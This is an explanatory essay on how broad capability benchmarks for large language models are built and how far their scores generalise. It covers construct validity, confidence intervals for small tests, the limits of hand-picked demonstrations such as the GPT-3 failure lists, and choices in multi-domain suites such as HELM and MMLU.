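# How broad capability evaluations of large language models are built and how far they generalise

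## From test questions to claims about ability

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. People can put almost any problem into words, so the same model will attempt a legal question, a piece of code and a harmony exercise. Broad capability evaluations test one model in many areas, including music knowledge, software use and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Researchers then use the results to describe what the model can do in general.

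For a long time, machine learning had little need for broad capability tests because each program did one thing. In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. Its answer was the Common Task Framework, in which everyone worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and the organisers scored each program on examples they had held back. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern testing to this framework. MNIST, a test from 1998, is typical of what followed. A program has to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, so a high score supports a claim about reading digits.

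Once models would attempt any task put into words, people wanted something different from a score and began to describe tests differently. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), a paper against giving AI systems human tests, traces this change. MNIST's creators called it a "dataset". MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects, was meant to measure knowledge that a model had picked up in training when it came out in 2020. By 2024, the team behind its successor, MMLU-Pro, was describing MMLU and other older tests as measures of "general intelligence", which the creators of those tests had never claimed. Freiesleben and Zezulka find this ironic because DARPA's framework had originally drawn researchers away from grand claims about general intelligence.

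### One claim, from bottom to top

Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 50 questions about music. Someone reports a score of 80% and adds that the model understands music.

An *item* is one question or task together with a rule for scoring the answer. "Which interval lies between C and the G above it?" becomes an item once somebody decides that "perfect fifth" earns a point. "Seven semitones" is also correct, but it earns nothing under a rule that accepts only an exact match. The *metric* turns the answers into a number, here the share that are right. A *test suite* is a collection of tests from several domains whose makers report them together, often as one number. A suite might combine the music questions with tests of law and arithmetic. Researchers use "benchmark" for both a single test and a suite. The *construct* is the ability that the items are meant to measure, such as understanding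 music, which nobody can observe directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, into its construct (multi-step mathematical reasoning), its items (grade-school word problems) and its metric (exact match). One can accept the word problems and the scoring rule and still doubt that together they measure mathematical reasoning.

Getting from "40 out of 50" to "understands music" involves several kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish them with an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. "The system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems" is a measurement. "It is proficient in competition-level algebra" is an interpretation of that measurement, and "it reasons about mathematics at a human level" is a claim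 about a construct. The score gives fair grounds for expecting good answers to questions from a linear algebra textbook, and anyone can check those answers directly. It is weak evidence of human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense and the ability to adapt. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a score may be good evidence for a small claim even when it is too weak to support a large one, which critics of testing often miss.

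### Five steps outward

The music claim can widen in five steps, and each needs evidence that the original 80% does not supply.

1. To new items from the same source. The model would also get about 80% on fifty more questions by the same writers. To show this, a tester needs fresh questions and some assurance against contamination, the presence of test items or their close relatives in the training data.
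2. To reworded items. The model would still be right if the question about C and G came in other words, or concerned D and A instead. The tester needs pairs of original and altered items, and has to know in advance how the right answer should change, if at all.
3. To other tasks that call on the same ability. A person who understands intervals can usually find the wrong note in a chord or transpose a tune for the clarinet. The evidence here is a different kind of test with the same construct behind it.
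4. To other abilities. Strength in music would be a sign of strength in, say, mathematics or reasoning at large. To support this one needs the scores of many models on many tests, to see whether they rise and fall together.
5. To real work. The model could prepare the parts for a school orchestra from an untidy manuscript, for a conductor who keeps changing the order of the movements. There is no answer key for that. Someone has to give the model the work and judge what comes back.

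Even generalising from a score to new items is less safe than it looks. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for it: the model must be independent of the items, the items must be independent random draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. With only 50 music questions, drawn at random from a large pool, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. If the questions are instead a convenience sample, taken from a website because they were handy, we can calculate an interval the same way, but it is unclear which pool of questions it describes.

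In the institute's *New Report* of February 2026, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology make a corresponding distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so one model can be clearly better than another on the fixed set while it remains unclear which would do better on the wider universe.

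The later of the five steps do not always depend on the earlier ones. A score on a music test might predict how well models prepare orchestral parts even if nobody can say what ability the two tasks share. A claim can also be limited to rankings instead of absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are a poor guide to how often a program will misclassify photographs in general. The ranking of programs carries over to other collections much better, and a ranking is enough for tracking engineering progress.

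### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct that testers say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl set out the concept in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Testers can measure spelling by dictating words and counting the errors, but they have no agreed measure of a trait such as anxiety against which to check a test.

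Cronbach and Meehl use an example to show how to deal with this problem. Suppose scores on test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). An investigator can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition. To test these explanations, the investigator checks what else X correlates with. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition now looks like a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations around a construct its *nomological network*, and they hold that the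 construct has no meaning apart from it.

The music claim has the same structure. An 80% score might come from musical understanding or from a good memory for textbook phrases, and the tester has to find a case where the two explanations predict different results. This also means that testers validate "only a principle for making inferences", in Cronbach and Meehl's words, rather than the test itself, since the same 50 questions can support one inference but not another.

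Later writers divide the evidence for validity into parts. Cronbach and Meehl placed content and predictive validity alongside construct validity, whereas Bean and colleagues place them under it. The classification matters little as long as someone checks each kind of validity.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a test's items fairly sample everything the construct includes. If all 50 music questions deal with Western notation, they leave out rhythm, listening skills and most of the world's musical traditions, so the score is evidence about knowledge of Western notation rather than of music as a whole.

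*Convergent validity* means that a test's scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* means that they do not agree too closely with measures of something else. Both ideas come from Campbell and Fiske's (1959) *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argue that agreement is the strongest evidence when the methods differ, because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Two multiple-choice tests can agree because both reward skill at multiple choice. As a warning, they cite a test of social intelligence from George Washington University. In data that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtest of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the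 test was not measuring a separate social ability. A music test for models would fail in the same way if its scores correlated as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on other music tests.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that somebody cares about. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may still predict something useful. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this idea to AI. If olympiad scores reliably forecast accuracy on college algebra, people can use them for that purpose without first settling the argument over "mathematical reasoning". This approach covers only outcomes that somebody has already checked, so a new use of the model requires either a new study or a construct to reason from.

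Coaching makes test scores harder to interpret, and it matters more for models than for schoolchildren because developers can train a model towards a test on an enormous scale. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's rule that a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but has poor validity if coaching improves only the score.

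None of this is routine yet for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Why a human test may not carry over

Examiners do not repeat all this work for every person who takes a test. A candidate who names intervals correctly can nearly always read a simple melody too, because people tend to learn those skills together. Examiners rely on this without thinking about it.

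In August 2023, when GPT-4's exam results were making news, the MIT Technology Review feature *Large language models aren’t people* (Heaven, 2023) collected researchers' doubts about whether a model's test score shows what the same score would show about a person. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said of a machine's result on a human test, "It doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human." Heaven added that a person who does well on one test will probably do well on a similar one, whereas a small change to a test could take a model from an A to an F. Heaven also conceded that this assumption has limits even for people, since exams favour those who are good at exams. The models in the feature are long out of date, but Mitchell's objection is still relevant because it concerns what a score means, which higher scores don't settle.

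Psychologists have mapped many of the links between cognitive abilities in people. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, in which narrow tasks such as continuing a number series belong to broad abilities such as reasoning. Reasoning correlates with working memory and other abilities, and a general factor, a single statistical dimension, accounts for much of what they share. Anyone who hears that a model "reasons well" is likely to assume that all these relationships hold for the model too, but they may not.

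Sühr and colleagues require *measurement invariance*, which holds when test-takers with the same level of a hidden trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In a standard model, the score on one item is X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the trait (say, musical understanding), α is a baseline, ε is noise, and the "loading" λ expresses how strongly the item depends on the trait. The question about C and G may have a large λ in people, since few learn the answer without learning some music, but λ could be close to zero in language models, because the answer appears on many web pages. The test still produces a score, which Sühr and colleagues compare to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a zero would not mean that the robot had died.

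A short exam works for people partly because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways, so a few good questions catch most misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a formal condition that a test for humans is valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that humans do. Exam writers also tailor questions to human limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is little evidence of ability on problems with large numbers. NIST analysed 22 models on a set of graduate-level science questions and found only a weak relation between how hard the questions were for the models and how hard their writers had rated them. Models and people may find different things difficult, but the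 writers may also have misjudged the difficulty for people.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Sühr and colleagues want new tests of traits defined specifically for AI systems. Freiesleben would start with the categories used for human abilities and revise them where they don't fit the data from models, arguing that readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the testers intend. That seems the better starting point for claims addressed to the public, provided that researchers actually make the revisions.

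A deeper dispute concerns what would make such a claim true. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too much to ask of language models at present, because research into their inner workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours. He requires only that the pattern of scores fit the network. On that reading, "the model understands music" means roughly that its results are related to each other as one would expect if it understood music. Testers can check this more thoroughly in models than in people, because it is easy to give the same model dozens of different tests, which few human volunteers would sit.

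## What a few chosen examples can show

People usually hear about a new model's abilities through a few transcripts. Someone tries the model on problems they chose, then publishes the answers that struck them, along with a conclusion about what the model understands. These transcripts are similar to medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a single patient whose illness took an unexpected turn. A good case report shows that something can happen, but not how often it does.

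If a transcript shows a model correctly transposing a tune for the clarinet, then the model can produce a correct transposition from that prompt. We can't tell from it how often the model would succeed, or whether it could manage an unfamiliar tune or a more awkward key. We also can't tell how the model arrived at the answer, since a well-known tune may appear in the training data already transposed.

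### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose a more careful tester draws 20 tunes at random from a large collection, and the model transposes all of them correctly. The tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model's failure rate is below about 14%, because a model that fails on 14% of tunes would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). For n successes in n tries, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 transpositions without a mistake.

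The usual formula for error bars, which gave the music test its interval of 69% to 91%, does not capture this. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. For a perfect score, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found some intervals with no width and others that ran outside the range from 0 to 100% on a real 20-question test of tool use, in which a model calls outside software to complete a task. They also simulated 80,000 small tests of imaginary models with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

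One method they recommend instead is an interval that Wilson published in 1927. It includes every candidate rate θ that would make the observed share of correct answers, p, unsurprising, meaning that |p − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where n is the number of tasks. The standard error now comes from the candidate rate rather than the observed share, so a perfect score no longer makes it zero. For 30 correct answers out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the model's failure rate could plausibly be as high as two tasks in five or as low as one in seven.

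Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula with large tests in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions. Small tests are even less reliable for comparing models than for measuring one. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a tester needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, even if both models answer the same questions.

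### The best of five tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. If someone shares only the best try, readers may well conclude that the model is reliable. A critic can also make a model look worse than it is by publishing only its mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 questions wrong.

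Reporting all the repeats fixes only part of this. Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts, which in simplified notation gives

variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

where V is how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, W is how much the result on one question varies between runs, K is the number of runs per question and n is the number of questions. More runs shrink only the W term. In Miller's worked example, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right. Unlimited repeats then remove two-thirds of the variance, and only new questions can reduce the rest. A hundred runs of one prompt are therefore good evidence about that prompt and very little evidence about the next one.

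Some testers avoid the variation by turning down the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero temperature, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers are now repeatable, but they come from a model with different settings, and the spread between questions has grown.

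### Forty questions that are really eight

The 40 questions in the earlier example might be about eight short stories, with five questions on each. If the model either understands a story and gets all five right or misunderstands it and gets all five wrong, the tester has only eight independent observations. The score of 30 out of 40 then becomes six out of eight, and the Wilson interval widens from 60–86% to 41–93%.

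Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Miller's correction adds up how far the scores within each group of related questions rise and fall together:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same group, with each pair counted in both orders. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. By that measure, the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as a thousand unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

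Even this correction is too optimistic for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every test size.

### Why more chosen examples do not help

All these intervals assume that the items, or at least whole groups of them, were sampled at random. Hand-picked examples violate that assumption, and no formula can correct for this unless the reader knows how the examples were chosen.

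When examples are selected for their results, adding more of them can make a biased estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. For example, if a model is right exactly half the time and someone publishes every success but only one in four failures, about 80% of the published answers will be correct. With 40 published examples, the 95% confidence interval around that figure is roughly 65% to 90%, and with 4,000 it is 79% to 81%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 50%.

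### The GPT-3 lists

The longest-running argument of this kind began in August 2020, when Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published six examples of mistakes by OpenAI's model GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis (2020) acknowledged that they had run few tests, because OpenAI had not given them access, but reported major problems in every domain they tried. Six examples can support a claim that problems exist, but the claim in the article's subtitle, that the program "has no idea what it's talking about", is much broader.

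Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) contains the complete record of 157 runs of about 80 prompts, most of them tried at two settings. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones that produced reasonable answers. They kept no record of the discarded prompts, which could have numbered ten or a thousand. Marcus and Davis acknowledge this and call their totals "essentially meaningless". If the game and GPT-3 had always given the same answers, the screening would have left only failures, so the 71 successes mostly indicate how much the answers varied between versions and runs.

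The items were also closely related. The first ten runs all used the cranberry juice story, with bleach, suntan lotion, lubricant or grape juice in the glass. Some of the grading is debatable. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using their eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

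In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six published prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and got four good answers, one borderline answer and one wrong one. *My Bet*, his Astral Codex Ten post reporting the results, describes a cycle in which developers show off a model and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones.

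Marcus and Davis rightly replied, and repeated in *How Not to Test GPT-3* in Communications of the ACM, that six examples are too few to measure progress and that a retest using only old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. Some old failures will also turn into successes even if the model hasn't changed. Under Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty, an unchanged model would get a third of its past failures right on a second random try, or two of Alexander's six. The four successes in Alexander's retest are too few above that to show that the model improved.

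Davis and Marcus (2022) also reran the whole list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. This time GPT-3 got 50% of 80 prompts right, compared with 45% of the runs in 2020, and its mistakes were less bizarre. But when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, it now answered five, although it had correctly answered seven in 2020. Davis and Marcus called the overall improvement slight, but their data can't really establish its size. If we treat the runs as independent, the five-point rise has a standard error of about seven points, so the data are compatible with either a large improvement or none.

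After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, an enthusiast gave it 15 of Marcus's old problems and judged every answer correct. Luck in resampling can't explain 15 out of 15. Training on the published examples might explain part of it, since the 2020 list often includes comments that give the right answer. Either way, performance on those prompts had clearly improved, but it was unclear how far the improvement extended beyond them.

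Alexander and Marcus were closer on that question than the tone of their exchange suggests. Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected them to. They disagreed about what new failures would mean. Alexander thought each list showed particular faults that the next model would mostly fix, whereas Marcus thought the supply of new failures showed a lack of real comprehension. A single list isn't enough to settle this, because we would need to know whether failures become harder to find as models improve, and that requires a record of how hard people looked.

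In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus objected that Microsoft's 2023 case study credited GPT-4 with a form of general intelligence even though outside scientists could not see the training data needed to test the claim.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and trained to improve its reasoning, was tested both on selected puzzles and on a fixed set of problems. Understanding AI reported in *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* that the model solved every text puzzle from the newsletter's earlier articles, and that it was surprisingly difficult to write new ones the model couldn't solve. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) reran 105 original problems that he and Scott Aaronson had given GPT-4 the year before. The model did much better than GPT-4 but was still well short of perfect, and it often failed on problems involving spatial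 reasoning. I expect both reports are accurate, but Davis's is better evidence of how far the progress went, because he had fixed the problems before the model existed and he reran the whole set.

### "Utterly incapable of reasoning"

Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, drew a much stronger conclusion from chosen problems. He gave GPT-4 21 problems, most of them newly written and the rest altered to make the model less likely to recognise them. GPT-4 solved none, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

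Many of Arkoudas's problems look easy. In one, a patient called Mable has a normal heart rate at 9 a.m. and normal blood pressure at 7 p.m., and dies at 11 p.m., and the question is whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say. Asked to count 27 negation signs, it counted 28, and on other runs gave totals as high as 54. Arkoudas also asked for a case in which P implies Q for every object, P is true of some object *a*, and Q is false of *a*. No such case can exist. GPT-4 offered one, answered under questioning that there might not be any, and then gave a supposed proof that there was.

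Arkoudas used new problems to reduce the risk of contamination. He avoided the multiple-choice questions used in most large test sets because a model can get them right for the wrong reasons. He wanted to read the model's explanations, which has to be done by hand. Those explanations are the most persuasive part of the paper. A wrong answer could be a slip, but a model that keeps contradicting itself about what "implies" means, after several chances to correct itself, has a problem that a percentage score would not have identified.

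Arkoudas also anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He wrote that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car will not care that the other three are fine. Whether that reply works depends on the claim being tested, and Arkoudas distinguishes two. One is that GPT-4 reasons well enough to serve as a ready-made component in science, medicine or engineering. Such a component must be reliable, so a few elementary failures are strong evidence against the claim, just as one wrong output shows that a sorting program has a bug.

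The other claim is that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person. Testing this comparison requires a fair sample of problems and some people to attempt them. One of the 21 problems was a version of the Wason selection task, in which the solver decides which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most adults also fail the standard abstract version. Arkoudas says that people need training to reason well, so the average person is a lower standard than his argument needs.

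Arkoudas's claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning is also universal, so a single case of real reasoning would refute it. He grants the model "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance", but says that if a person made these mistakes, he would attribute their successes to memorisation or cheating. That explanation may sometimes be right, but it needs evidence in each case, just as an admirer would need evidence to blame each failure on a badly worded prompt. The psychologist Tomer Ullman argues more narrowly that failures on false-belief tests should outweigh average success.

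Bad prompts cause some failures. In *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the blogger found the paper's conclusion consistent with their own, more limited experiments. But a reader pointed to research in which models did better after researchers changed the prompts or combined several attempts at an answer. An earlier post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, reports that GPT-3 handled all the examples that Marcus had used against its predecessor, GPT-2. The prompt began by telling the model that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers questions "clearly and correctly". A failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although it is good evidence of what a user who types that prompt will get.

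Marcus's later criticism is easier to defend because it is narrower. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, cites failures on classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that reasoning models could not *reliably* reason beyond the kinds of problems they were trained on. Repeated failures can support a claim about the reliability of the models tested, but they cannot establish what later models will be unable to do.

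### What exploration is good for

People can't write a test for an ability or weakness that hasn't occurred to them. Marcus and Davis remark that people had tested models on arithmetic for years before anyone thought to check whether the models could count. In 2022 researchers reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved the answers. Marcus and Davis quickly found cases where it didn't help, but a tester using only a fixed set of prompts would never have discovered the effect.

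Informal testing also suggests which abilities to measure separately. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025) describes a collection of easy problems, many of which most models still failed without extended reasoning. The lab saw large gaps between abilities that normally go together in people, such as logical reasoning and awareness of one's own thinking. A few examples can't establish that pattern, but they give a good reason to look for it in a larger set of scores.

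Marcus and Davis object to small samples but accept that one example can be worth reporting. If a model solves a complicated problem clearly unlike anything in its training data, that is an interesting success, and if it gets a simple problem wrong, there is a gap somewhere. One success also refutes the claim that no language model can do a certain task. The critics' lists have therefore held up badly as predictions of what this kind of model could never do, but much better as descriptions of the model being tested.

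### Making a demonstration informative

The most useful change is to choose the items before seeing any answers. Results on 20 tunes drawn at random from a songbook are better evidence of a model's success rate than results on 200 tunes selected after seeing its attempts. A tester who has to write the items can at least decide in advance how many to write and keep all of them, including those that turn out to be boring.

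The tester should then report every attempt, with the model version, the settings and the number of runs. Marcus and Davis did this for GPT-3 itself, including the runs they repeated because of typing errors, but they had no log of the screening. Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* offers a partial remedy. He describes the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says that he left out about ten correct answers to one story, so a reader can add them back to the count. Readers also need to know what any error bars cover. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) calls for researchers to name the source of variation, such as the random drawing of some parameter, and to state their assumptions.

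Controls allow a small demonstration to help explain why a model succeeded. The cranberry juice story includes one. At zero temperature, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was hospitalised after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis counted these as three successes. When the drink was harmless grape juice, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died. That answer makes the three successes poor evidence that GPT-3 could tell what is poisonous, because it may have given the story an unhappy ending whatever the drink was. The Hawking prompt also needs a control, in which the same questions are asked without the flattering introduction.

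Other people need the exact prompts to repeat the test and try variations. But if the prompts are published, the next model may be trained on them, which would make a later success harder to interpret. A tester can keep some items from the same batch private to use on later models. Marcus and Davis also asked AI companies for a way to mark test examples so that developers would leave them out of training.

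## How a multi-domain test suite is built

A music school might want a language model in its front office to answer messages from pupils and parents, move lessons in the booking system and answer occasional questions about the theory exam. Before using the model, the school decides to test it on tool use, knowledge of music and *theory of mind*, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Theory of mind matters here because a lot of trouble in a school office starts when someone misses an announcement. Even a suite this small requires many decisions, and several of them can change which model ranks first.

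Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published benchmarks, which gives us a rough picture of how well researchers handle these decisions. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers removed 77 more and answered 21 questions about each remaining article.

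Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect. The statistic is (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is the share of matching answers and k is the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, 0.52 means that the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. This level of agreement is only moderate, so the review's percentages are best treated as approximate.

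The review also does not cover tests that AI companies released without peer review, or tests from specialist journals. Bean and colleagues excluded anything that required audio or video, so the review has little bearing on tests of musical listening. They could count only what the articles reported, so they could not distinguish a builder who made a check but didn't report it from one who never made it.

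### Choosing the domains

Unlike the school, builders of general test suites have no job description from which to take their domains, and they have used very different substitutes.

GLUE's builders informally asked colleagues for ideas for the 2018 suite of language tasks and got 30 proposals. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), the builders filtered these mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models already did too well, and ended up with eight or nine tasks.

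*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students built MMLU by collecting 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for graduate school admission. The questions cover 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. MMLU is far broader than GLUE, but its coverage depends on which subjects people write exam questions for and post online. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided abilities that almost every child has, which earlier tests had concentrated on. Noticing that a parent hasn't heard about a cancelled lesson is one such ability, and licensing exams don't test it.

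BIG-bench (2022) relied on open contributions from researchers, who proposed and built the tasks. An open call can bring in ideas that no small team would have had, but the resulting suite depends on who volunteers. A domain that interests no contributor gets no tasks, even if nobody meant to exclude it.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to make such gaps visible. Their suite, HELM, divides what could be tested into "scenarios", each combining a task, a domain and a language. The domain specifies what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when. For example, one scenario is answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English. They drew the tasks from the subject tracks of a major 2022 language-processing conference, keeping those that ordinary users would meet, such as question answering and summarisation. They then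 paired each of 16 core scenarios with seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and managed to measure 98 of the 112 combinations.

HELM's choice of tasks is biased towards those with a long research tradition. Liang and colleagues concede that these are not necessarily the tasks that matter most to society, and that companies were already selling language models for uses the field had never studied. They also couldn't test every combination of task, domain and language, so they tried to cover each of the three separately. A model might summarise news and answer medical questions well but summarise medical notes badly, and a suite built this way could miss that weakness. HELM's advantage is that its builders list what is missing. They mention, for example, that hardly any datasets contain text by elderly speakers.

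The best-known composite of 2026 is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 5, launched in October, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company wants tasks that resemble current real-world use, but it also needs tests that still separate the best models. It removed IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September because of *saturation*, which means that the best models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. Removing saturated tests makes sense for a ranking, but those tests may cover things that users do every day, and repeated removals gradually turn the index into a measure of what is still hard for models.

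The research group Epoch AI starts from questions about AI's effects and looks for tests that would help answer them. One question in its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is whether a model can improve at a task just by repeating it. That led to a test in which models repeatedly play a long, campaign-style board game. By August, the models had shown little or no improvement. A domain chosen this way has a clear purpose from the start, and even a finding of no improvement is informative. The drawback is that nine questions about economic impact and the pace of research won't lead to tests in domains such as music.

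### Defining each construct

The names of the school's domains are too vague to build a test from. "Music" could mean naming a chord, hearing that a violin is flat, or knowing which pieces suit a nervous ten-year-old.

Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the articles therefore had a widely agreed definition. Some terms, such as reasoning, have no agreed definition, so using a contested one isn't necessarily a fault, but readers need to know which one the builder chose. Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the term excludes, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

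The school settles on the following:

- *False belief*: given a short story in which something changes, the model can tell what a person who may have missed the change will think or do. Remembering the story is necessary but doesn't count as the ability itself.
- *Tool use*: the model can carry out a request by reading and altering records in the booking system, without altering anything the request did not cover.
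- *Music*: the model knows the theory and repertoire that the school teaches, as far as someone can ask about them in writing. Listening and playing are excluded.

The last definition is narrow, so the school should report the result as "written music knowledge" rather than "music". Even this knowledge has several parts. A pupil might ask about rhythm, harmony or the history of the sonata, and a single score would not show that a model is very weak at one of them. In the review, 61.2% of benchmarks treated their construct as a composite of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately.

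Definitions also help builders keep unwanted abilities out of a test. If a false-belief story says that the lesson moved to "forty minutes before the end of the second rehearsal", a model may fail because of the arithmetic. GLUE had this problem on a large scale. Raji and colleagues object that it mixed knowledge of how English works, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit, so a low score could come from a lack of either. The simplest remedy is to rewrite the item without the unwanted difficulty. Where that is impossible, the builder can test the extra skill separately and see how many failures it explains.

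### Writing and sampling the items

Most benchmarks in the review combined items from more than one source. Of all the benchmarks, 43.3% included new handwritten items, 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and similar sources, and 31.2% used items generated by language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as invented conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes.

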